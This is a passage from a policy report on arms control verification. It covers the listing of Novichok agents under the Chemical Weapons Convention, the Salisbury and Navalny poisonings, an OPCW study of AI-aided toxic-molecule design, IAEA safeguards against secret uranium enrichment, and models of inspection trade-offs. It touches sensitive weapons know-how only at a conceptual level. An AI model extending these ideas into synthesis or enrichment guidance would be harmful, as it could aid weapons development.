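Vil Mirzayanov, a former analytical chemist in the Soviet programme, published the structures of several agents in his book *State Secrets* (2008). This weakened the case for secrecy, yet no government proposed a change to the schedules for another ten years. Kelle recounts in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered the subject in 2011. Published accounts contradicted one another, and the board had no data to confirm any of them. Well-informed governments may have had another reason not to make a formal proposal, because it would have confirmed which account was right.

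### Salisbury and the rival proposals

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had defected to Britain, and his daughter in Salisbury. Nine days later Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated and that it had failed for years to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s. Russia rejected the accusations.

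At the end of June two residents of nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same agent. One of them, Dawn Sturgess, sprayed the contents on her wrists and died nine days later. The United Kingdom (2026) told the Executive Council that an independent inquiry had concluded in December 2025 that Russia was responsible for her death.

Other members soon noticed that the agent was on none of the schedules. Guatemala raised the possibility of an amendment on 4 April 2018. Two weeks later, Russia itself suggested that the OPCW's director-general draft one. But only a member state can formally propose a change, and none did until October.

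An ordinary amendment to the convention fails if a single member votes against it. Article XV provides a simplified procedure for technical changes to the annexes, including the schedules:

1. A member sends a proposal to the director-general, who evaluates it.
2. The Executive Council recommends that members accept or reject the proposal.
3. Members have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation becomes final.
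4. If any member objects, the full Conference of the States Parties decides, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority.
5. An approved change takes effect 180 days after formal notification.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two broad families of Novichoks, one of which included the Salisbury agent. Kelle reports an estimate that the family descriptions cover about 300 billion theoretically possible molecules, almost none of which have ever been made. On 30 November 2018, Russia submitted its own package, which reduced the same two families to seven molecules and added three other groups of chemicals.

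Russia argued that the Western families might include substances of fairly low toxicity, and that two families might not be enough. A broad family prevents a weapons chemist from escaping the list with a small change to a listed molecule, but it is harder to apply. Kelle points out that a chemist can easily compare a molecule with a family description, while many of the officials who have to apply the schedules cannot. They need a list of names or software that does the comparison for them.

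### One objection and a vote of the full conference

The Executive Council recommended the Western proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. On 25 February the council rejected the Russian package, largely because the OPCW's staff had found that one of its five parts did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

On 9 April, five days before the Western proposal would have become final, Russia objected to it. The same day, Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian package. These objections sent both proposals to the full conference's November session. Russia suggested merging them, but the three Western sponsors insisted on separate decisions. In September, Russia dropped the disputed part of its package.

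The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, the first change ever made to the schedules. Schedule 1 gained the two broad families, one further Novichok, and two families of carbamates, nerve agents that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

If no state had objected, the Western proposal would have taken effect in October 2019, so the dispute caused a delay of about eight months. But the schedules also gained the extra Novichok and the carbamates, which only Russia had proposed. Russia had less power to obstruct than it did under New START, where the clause on new kinds of weapon required Russia's consent. If Russia had held out in November, two-thirds of the conference could have outvoted it.

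The new entries did not require states to declare facilities they had already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after Britain accused it, Russia announced that it would demolish the centre at Shikhany. Costanzi and Koblentz note that if the demolition was complete by June 2020, Russia would never have to declare the site under the new rules.

### The first attack on Navalny

In their April 2020 article, published two months before the new entries took effect, Costanzi and Koblentz identified gaps in them. Another family of Novichoks that Mirzayanov had described was still not on any schedule, and the entry for the single extra Novichok left out that agent's close relatives. They urged members to add both groups.

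In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent and later flown to Germany for treatment. At Germany's request, an OPCW team took samples from him. On 6 October the organisation reported that the agent resembled several of the newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule. *Next Steps in Strengthening Controls Over Novichok Agents and Precursors* (Walker, 2021) counts four known families of Novichoks. The amendment covered two of them fully and a third in part. Walker thinks the Navalny agent probably came from the fourth, which the amendment did not cover.

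The updated list therefore omitted the next agent that attackers used, although outside experts had pointed out the gap in advance. It is not known whether the attackers chose the agent because it was unlisted, but doing so would have given them little legal advantage. A stock of an unlisted agent kept for killing people is still a chemical weapon under Article II, and members must declare and destroy it. The Arms Control Association's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) describes such agents as technically not subject to declaration and destruction, but that is true only of the declarations that depend on the schedules.

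Walker asked the convention's members to list all four families and the ingredients for making them. The Australia Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, had already added 22 such ingredients to its own list after Salisbury. The group could act without the consent of the convention's other members.

Russia first invited an OPCW team to help clarify what had happened to Navalny, but the visit never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members put formal questions to Russia, which replied with a long set of documents that did not answer them. The European Union (2026) said in March 2026 that it was still waiting for a credible response.

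No member asked for a challenge inspection, which Russia would have had no right to refuse. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* reports that no member has ever requested one. Kelle doubts an inspection would have produced more than circumstantial evidence about the 2020 attack, and expects it would have divided the members further.

### Epibatidine

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) announced that national laboratories had found epibatidine in samples from his body. The five governments concluded that poisoning was highly likely the cause of death. Epibatidine is a toxin found in South American frogs and does not occur naturally in Russia. Chemists have also made it in laboratories since the 1990s. They hoped to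 develop painkillers from it but gave up because a safe dose was too hard to control.

Epibatidine is not on any of the three schedules, which name only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, both in Schedule 1. Using epibatidine to kill someone is still illegal under the general-purpose criterion. The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, confirmed this to the five governments on 2 March 2026 and added that it makes no difference whether the poison came from a frog or a laboratory.

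Russia denied the poisoning and disputed the OPCW's authority to discuss it. Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* (2026) reports that Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, argued that toxins fall under the Biological Weapons Convention instead. The argument is weak because ricin and saxitoxin, which also come from living things, have been in Schedule 1 from the start. Arias told the council that a toxin can fall under both conventions.

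If epibatidine had been in Schedule 1, Tarabrin would have had no plausible case, but inspectors would probably not have prevented the killing. An assassin needs far less than the 100 grams a year that a research laboratory can make without declaring it, and a secret laboratory would declare nothing anyway. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that an ordinary chemical laboratory had probably made the poison and could have removed the traces before inspectors arrived. He also considers epibatidine too difficult and expensive to make for battlefield use. The schedules are better suited to revealing preparations for chemical warfare, which was the main concern of the states negotiating the convention in the 1980s.

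### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a ban much like the general-purpose criterion. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no schedules that a new agent could fall outside, but it also has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme until the early 1990s.

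A member that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The text does not expressly prohibit the use of biological weapons either, so members had to agree at a 1996 review conference that using them would violate the convention. No member has to open its laboratories to visitors, though some have. In 2018, for example, Georgia allowed a visit to a research centre that Russia had accused of breaking the rules.

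Compared with this, the gaps in the chemical schedules are a limited problem. OPCW inspectors have a legal right to visit declared sites, and the organisation can send experts to collect samples when a member asks for help.

### What laboratories can identify

The OPCW's designated laboratories, which are national laboratories it has approved, performed well in both Novichok cases. They confirmed Britain's identification of the Salisbury agent by 12 April 2018, less than six weeks after the attack, and identified the agent used on Navalny about seven weeks after he fell ill. Neither agent was on the convention's schedules at the time, but laboratories identify a molecule from its measured properties, whether or not it is listed.

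Listing a substance still helps the chemists, who work faster when they have reference data on it. After the amendment, the OPCW added data on some of the new entries to the database that its inspectors and laboratories use. Kelle reports that the Scientific Advisory Board had recommended adding such data for new types of nerve agent.

The epibatidine case was slower. The five governments announced their finding two years after Navalny died, but their statement did not say when their laboratories received the samples, so the delay is a poor measure of how long the analysis took. They also had to obtain samples from Navalny's body after he had died in the custody of the state they suspected.

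Laboratory work of this kind begins only after someone has used a weapon, and it identifies the chemical but not who used it. In 2018 and 2020 the OPCW confirmed which nerve agents the attackers had used without declaring Russia responsible. Arias says that its staff have a standing mandate to identify perpetrators only in Syria. For any other country, the members have to decide case by case.

Some members have punished Russia by other means. On 3 July 2026 the European Union sanctioned six Russians it linked to developing chemical weapons, including epibatidine, according to the Centre for Journalistic Investigations, a Ukrainian outlet. Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in November 2026 that Russia had received 46 votes and failed for the fourth year running to win a seat.

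### AI-aided chemistry and verification by list

Chemists now use AI to propose molecules with chosen properties, predict how toxic they are, and plan how to make them. Arias set up a working group in December 2024 to study what this means for the convention. Its report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that thousands of chemicals similar to known agents could be about as lethal yet fall outside current controls. AI could also help someone plan how to make a known agent from unlisted ingredients. The group calls these "blind spots" in verification.

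One piece of evidence it cites is a widely discussed 2022 experiment in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model, and the model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic, some related to known chemical weapons. The group also expects AI to reduce the need for practical experience, which has been one of the main obstacles to making nerve agents. Another has been the difficulty of getting ingredients and specialised equipment, which planning software does not remove.

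Automated laboratories could weaken that obstacle too. Cloud laboratories carry out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. The group cites a RAND study that found 15 organisations offering such services. Their customers may never buy or handle the chemicals, so investigators could not rely on purchase records alone. The group therefore wants the OPCW to develop a list of warning signs that includes digital ones, such as unusual queries to software that plans chemical syntheses. It also suggests that providers check users' identities and screen requests for dangerous chemicals.

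There is stronger evidence that software can propose lethal molecules than that anyone could make them with its help. A molecule that a model predicts to be lethal may be unstable, impossible to make or much less toxic than expected. Predictions are uncertain even for the Novichoks, since Costanzi and Koblentz note that computational studies have not agreed with the very high toxicity that Mirzayanov reported. The schedules had gaps long before these tools existed, and Soviet chemists developed the Novichoks without them. AI could make such gaps much more numerous and easier for less experienced people to find.

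None of the group's 16 recommendations asks members to change the schedules. Hotchkiss and Mousannif explain in their presentation of the report, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, that the group considered only the science and left political questions to the director-general and the member states. The group does recommend that the OPCW consider using AI to search for dangerous relatives of known agents, and for ways of making known agents without listed ingredients. Laboratories could then prepare to recognise these chemicals before anyone uses them. But if members added the results to the public schedules, they would be publishing a guide to new poisons. That danger was one reason Western governments stayed silent about the Novichoks in the 1990s.

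## Nuclear safeguards: production outside the declared sites

The lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention can never name every poison. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because, in practice, every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Baker notes that obtaining one of these is the hardest step in making a bomb, and that both are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses measures called safeguards to check that states without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. Before 1991, its inspectors concentrated on material that states had declared. That year, they discovered that Iraq had been building undeclared plants to make its own nuclear material.

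### Accounting for declared material

Safeguards rest on material accountancy, which resembles the audit of a warehouse. The operator of a plant records the nuclear material that arrives and leaves, and periodically measures what is in stock. Inspectors check the records, repeat some of the measurements and calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

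If a plant starts with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 900 kg, it should have 400 kg left. If inspectors find only 397 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, or it may be a measurement error or residue in the pipes. Seals and cameras help narrow this down by showing whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit.

The IAEA compares losses of nuclear material with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount with which a state might be able to make one bomb. Its timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should detect a loss of that size, and roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

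| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Accountancy is less precise at very large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

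The more serious weakness was the assumption that a state that wanted a bomb would take the material from its civilian industry, because plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium were expensive and hard to hide. States had to declare all their nuclear material, and the IAEA could ask for a special inspection if it suspected that they had not. In practice, inspectors kept to agreed points in declared plants, which was reasonable as long as the assumption held. But if a state secretly built a separate production line, its declared plants would pass every audit because no material would be missing from them.

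### Iraq's second production line

IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraqi scientists were secretly experimenting with uranium enrichment at the same site, in buildings that the inspectors did not enter.

The ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War gave inspectors far wider powers than any safeguards agreement. IAEA (1992) recounts that Iraqi officials at first readily showed inspectors the pits where they had put nuclear material and helped to verify it. But in June they refused the second team access to some sites. By September inspectors had uncovered two industrial-scale enrichment plants, one at Tarmiya and an unfinished duplicate at Ash Sharqat.

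Both plants were for electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the 1940s to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238 and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. A separator, or calutron, gives uranium atoms an electric charge and shoots them through a magnetic field, which bends their path into a half-circle. The heavier atoms follow a slightly wider curve, because the radius grows with the square root of the mass, and √(238/235) is about 1.0064. In Iraq's larger machines, which had a beam radius of 1.2 metres, the two isotopes would land about 15 millimetres apart (2 × 1.2 m × 0.0064), far enough for separate collectors to catch them.

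According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, American analysts had discounted calutrons because the machines had been slow and inefficient in the 1940s. Most experts expected Iraq to use gas centrifuges. Iraq was working on both but gave centrifuges lower priority. Calutrons made little commercial sense, but a government that wants a few bombs can accept a process that no power company would pay for.

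Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq’s Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that the programme had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and might have cost $5–10 billion over ten years. They thought Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq’s Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* reports that eight large separators were in limited operation at Tarmiya when the war began. Iraq declared 640 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2 per cent from Tuwaitha and 685 grams at 3 per cent from Tarmiya, which together contained about 67 grams of uranium-235, less than 0.3 per cent of a significant quantity. The 18-to-30-month estimate therefore depended on how quickly Iraq could have installed the remaining machines and made them work reliably.

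Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement by processing undeclared uranium, but better auditing of the declared reactors would not have exposed the calutrons.

### Looking for undeclared activity

South Africa and North Korea also added to the pressure for reform, according to NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*. South Africa disclosed that it had built and dismantled a secret arsenal, and North Korea gave the IAEA inaccurate declarations. In 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two North Korean sites, but North Korea refused.

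Some repairs required no new treaty. Under the original rules, a state did not have to tell the IAEA about a new plant's design until 180 days before the plant was due to receive nuclear material. In 1992 the IAEA's board asked states to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Iran had not yet accepted the 1992 change, so it could argue that it did not yet have to declare the enrichment plant it was building at Natanz. Later inspections found that it had broken its obligations in other ways.

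The IAEA also began environmental sampling. Enrichment plants release microscopic particles that settle on walls, floors and equipment. Inspectors wipe these surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in individual particles. A particle with 60 per cent uranium-235 must have come from enriched material, but that material may have been enriched elsewhere. Iran attributed some of the particles that inspectors found in the country in 2003 to second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, and the IAEA later judged this plausible for most of the highly enriched particles.

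Wider access required states' consent. In May 1997, about six years after the discoveries in Iraq, the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which each state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that adopts it must also declare its uranium mines, its workshops for centrifuge parts, and nuclear fuel research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can ask to take samples elsewhere in the country if they find an inconsistency. Before the protocol, they could already request special inspections, but Baker points out that the protocol made it much easier politically to visit a suspicious site.

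Satellite images help the IAEA decide where to look. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial images, carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications and collected nearly 1,000 samples.

The agency now also assesses each state as a whole. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains how analysts map the routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb. A state might divert reactor fuel to a secret enrichment plant, for example, or mine and enrich uranium entirely in secret. The analysts estimate how long each route would take, using a standard model of an undeclared plant that experts from member states helped to define. Routes that a state could complete in two years or less generally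 get more attention than those that would take five or more. To detect the secret steps, the agency relies mainly on the protocol's wider access and on analysis at headquarters. By mid-2025 it had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, all of which had a protocol in force and had already satisfied the agency that they had no undeclared material.

Baker found no known major safeguards failure in states with the protocol. This record is encouraging but hard to interpret, because nobody would know about a plant that inspectors had missed, and a state that intends to cheat can decline to sign the protocol.

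### States without a protocol

On 30 June 2025, 144 states had an additional protocol in force, and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. Some of the 47 have very little nuclear industry, but the group also includes Iran, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, which matter more. Brazil enriches uranium and, according to Hiroshima for Peace, opposes making the voluntary protocol a standard part of safeguards. Algeria signed a protocol in 2018 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*.

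The IAEA can conclude less about states without an additional protocol. Energy Jobline (2025) reports that for 31 such states, the agency could conclude for 2024 only that declared material had remained in peaceful use. It could have concluded the same about Iraq before the Gulf War.

Saudi Arabia has accepted basic safeguards but has not signed the protocol. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a planned nuclear agreement with the United States would let inspectors go anywhere on a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there. This access would apply only to declared sites, and the deal would not forbid enrichment. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the terms "very satisfactory". He was running for UN secretary-general at the time and needed the United States at least not to oppose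 him.

### Smaller enrichment plants

A state that enriches uranium in secret today would probably use gas centrifuges, which are much easier to hide than calutrons. A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a narrow cylinder so fast that the heavier molecules gather near the wall. Each machine separates only a little, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them. Gaseous diffusion, the main method during the Cold War, forced the gas through porous barriers and used roughly 50 times as much electricity for the same separation. Diffusion plants were among the largest industrial buildings in the world. A small centrifuge plant fits into an ordinary-looking warehouse or a tunnel and uses too little electricity to stand out.

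Satellite analysts have little to distinguish an undeclared centrifuge plant from other buildings, a problem that would also affect a search for undeclared data centres. Environmental sampling is less useful too, because the gas inside centrifuges is at low pressure and a leak tends to draw air in rather than let uranium out. To find traces, inspectors have usually had to enter the building or get close to it. Other clues come from purchases of special materials, the workshops that make the centrifuges, and informants.

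A secret plant also needs uranium. If the operators take it from declared stocks, material accountancy may reveal the loss. If they already have partly enriched uranium, the plant can be much smaller, because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done in the early stages, and nearly all of it is done by the time the uranium reaches 60 per cent enrichment.

Laser enrichment, which uses light tuned to affect only one isotope, could make detection even harder because a plant could in principle be more compact still. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77 per cent. This was a laboratory experiment that produced far too little material for a bomb. South Korea reported it after its additional protocol took effect, so the wider duty to declare helped reveal even a very small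 activity.

North Korea shows both the value and the limits of satellite monitoring. Its government expelled IAEA inspectors in 2009, and the agency now relies mainly on satellite images. The agency has still been able to report on enrichment at Kangson and an expansion of the plant at Yongbyon. But analysts were watching places they already suspected, which is easier than finding a new plant in an unknown location.

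### Iran in late 2026

Iran signed an additional protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the terms voluntarily until 2006, and again under the 2015 nuclear deal until February 2021. Since then, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make, assemble and test centrifuges. The agency therefore cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has.

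The IAEA could still account for Iran's declared uranium until Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* notes that inspectors should normally check such material every month. By November 2026 they had not checked it for 17 months.

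Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the attacks, and the IAEA had planned to inspect it on 13 June. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex there, but Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran may also have other places to rebuild. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) identifies the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain as a possible site for making centrifuges and enriching uranium.

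A new access agreement in September 2025 lasted until November, when Iran ended it. Further American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026. Iran says that the attacks and continuing threats have made normal safeguards legally untenable and impracticable. The IAEA replies that no circumstances allow a state to suspend its safeguards agreement. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the agency's only inspections in Iran in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. ANI's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026) reported on 30 November that Iran was still refusing wider access.

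War and Iran's decisions, rather than any advance in enrichment, caused this loss of access. But compact centrifuges make the loss more dangerous, because a small plant could now finish enriching the missing uranium. In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium. The agency could not tell from satellite images what the vehicles were carrying.

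## How far technology was the cause

Politics and technology are as hard to separate in the earlier cases as they are in Iran. Dates help, because a technology cannot have surprised a government that knew about it when signing the agreement.

| Gap or dispute | When governments knew of the technology | Agreement signed | Repair in force | What prompted the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground tests (Limited Test Ban Treaty) | Before signature | 1963 | 1990, partial (150-kiloton limit) | Joint measurements at test sites in 1988 |
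| Secret enrichment plants (Non-Proliferation Treaty) | 1940s | 1968 | From 1997, in states that accept the Additional Protocol | Discoveries in Iraq in 1991 |
| MIRVs (SALT I) | By 1965 | 1972 | 1994 (START I) | Soviet acceptance of inspections in the later 1980s |
| Novichoks (Chemical Weapons Convention) | 1970s in Moscow, by the 1990s in the West | 1993 | 2020, partial | Salisbury attack in 2018 |
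| Simulation (Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty) | Before signature | 1996 | None | – |
| Armed drones (INF Treaty) | In American use from 2001 | 1987 | None | – |
| Poseidon and Burevestnik (New START) | Public from 2018 | 2010 | None | – |

In five of the seven cases, at least one negotiating government knew about the technology before it signed. The four repairs took effect 22 to 29 years after the original agreements were signed, and three of them were incomplete. Governments acted much faster after something had gone publicly wrong. The IAEA's board approved wider inspections about six years after the discoveries in Iraq, and the Novichok entries took effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

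Some treaties meant to fix gaps in earlier ones stalled after they were signed. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have limited MIRVs but never took legal force, and the comprehensive test ban still has not. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, examined 128 agreements for features that might explain why states sign but fail to ratify. The number of verification mechanisms, the presence of dispute procedures and the choice between a bilateral and a multilateral treaty had no statistically significant effect. The researchers suspect domestic politics is the reason, based on other research and individual cases, but they cannot show this from their data.

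### Surprise and choice

The armed drones and the two Russian weapons come closest to being surprises, although New START's drafters expected new kinds of weapon in general and wrote a clause about them. Governments have more often misjudged how someone would use a machine they already knew. Before the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew on board before sinking the ship. Lamberth and Scharre recount that Germany at first tried to comply, which exposed its submarines to even lightly armed merchant ships. American analysts similarly misjudged Iraq's interest in calutrons.

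In other cases a government wanted the gap. Nixon and Kissinger intended to keep the American lead in MIRVs, and Clinton made a well-funded simulation programme a condition of supporting the test ban. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims in negotiations, and finds that governments usually pursue several at once. A freeze on launchers with no limit on warheads suited a government that wanted both stability and advantage, since it stopped the Soviet Union from building silos and left the American MIRV programme alone.

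*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) raises an objection to this explanation. A government that wants superiority should still want it as cheaply as possible, so it ought to prefer a deal that preserves its lead and spares both sides the expense of a race. But the weaker side has to agree to such a deal, and Brezhnev refused one on MIRVs in 1973.

### What inspections give away

Closing a gap can also require concessions the parties are unwilling to make, usually access to secret sites. Coe and Vaynman explain why states that race because they fear secret cheating rarely let inspectors look everywhere, even though doing so would save both sides the cost of the race. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

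Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the watching state detects it if it has not yet succeeded. S is the value that the deal creates by avoiding conflict and arming costs, G is what the cheat gains by succeeding rather than being punished, and k is the cost of trying. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the deal deters cheating if

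[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the chance that the cheating is discovered, multiplied by what the cheat then loses. The right side is the temptation to cheat. With S = 10, G = 40 and k = 0.5, monitoring must catch at least 28 per cent of attempts if a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period. If new technology raises that chance to 20 per cent and nothing else changes, the minimum rises to 69 per cent.

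Monitoring also has an upper limit. Beyond some level of access, the watching state learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If that level corresponds to a detection rate of 50 per cent, a deal is possible with the slower technology but not the faster one. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing of military value, the two states could always find a workable deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

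In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The security office that guarded him had also concealed the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. When Iraq obstructed inspections of the palaces, senior American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996.

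Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its army and air force because it feared they would expose how few supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 avoided the problem by limiting large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies and journalists could see them.

Coe and Vaynman use the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets to explain why arms control agreements are rare, but it also helps to explain why drafters accept weak proxies. The exemption for underground tests in 1963 and the limits on silos in 1972 both let the superpowers avoid admitting inspectors. A limit on simulation would require inspectors to examine weapons codes, which are among a nuclear power's most closely guarded secrets. With the Novichoks, the drawback was having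 to describe the agents in a public list.

Cost therefore explains more of the cases in the table than surprise does. Choice still explains the MIRV case, because some of Kissinger's advisers thought the United States could monitor a ban without inspectors on the ground.

### Military and civilian uses

The drawbacks of inspection depend partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes them using two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on a technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert civilian versions into weapons. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector who visits one factory or base is likely to learn about much else.

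| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Inspections reveal too much, but states can often monitor from outside: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States need close inspections but can tolerate them: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology |

Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1962 American intelligence reported that Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. Satellites became harder to tell apart. Early ones did a few specialised jobs, but by the 1980s they served armies, shipping companies and surveyors, and a spacecraft that could dock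 with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate limits on anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the United States could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless.

The two articles differ on why SALT I succeeded after a proposed missile freeze had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that the missiles had become easier to recognise. Both changes probably helped, but they happened too close together for this one comparison to separate their effects.

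Vaynman and Volpe's variables are better at predicting whether states can reach an agreement than whether it will last. Long-range missiles belong to the category where agreement is easiest, yet MIRVs undermined SALT I. Satellite images could show whether a site was a missile silo or a space centre, but not whether a missile carried one warhead or several.

Vaynman and Volpe also expect AI to fall in the dead zone. That forecast goes beyond their data, because they left out technologies, such as electricity, that only enable or improve weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology.

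### Who decides what is adequate

Verification technology improved greatly during the Cold War, but governments did not become steadily easier to satisfy. Gallagher (2019) argues in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* that how much verification people demand depends on what they believe about the other side and about nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, American strategists such as Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin thought that both superpowers wanted to avoid nuclear war and that satellites were good enough for limited agreements. The Reagan administration assumed that Soviet leaders were aggressive and untrustworthy. In Gallagher's view, such assumptions have changed more for political reasons than because evidence disproved them.

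Opponents of an agreement can also use technical doubts to block it. Daley gives the example of cavity decoupling, in which a country sets off a nuclear test inside a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic signal. The method is real, but its usefulness depends on the rock, how the cavity is built and whether other signs reveal the test. Opponents of a test ban assumed that all these factors would favor a cheating country, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out. Seismologists could narrow the range of plausible answers but not decide how much risk a government should accept.

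In her dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), Gallagher attributes failed talks to two causes. Rivals who monitor each other have incentives to cheat and spy, which makes a stable arrangement hard to design, and opponents of an agreement deliberately make it harder. Coe and Vaynman give politics a smaller role. They argue that domestic quarrels over verification are hard to settle only because giving inspectors access is dangerous. Otherwise, each side could accept whatever inspections the other side's sceptics demanded.

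The INF negotiations support Gallagher's view. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. Moscow refused, and American officials later decided that they could not accept such inspections either. By 1987 the two governments had agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. The missiles had changed little, but agreement became possible because better procedures reduced the harm that inspections could do and Soviet leaders came to see them as less of a threat.

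### Whether faster innovation changes the pattern

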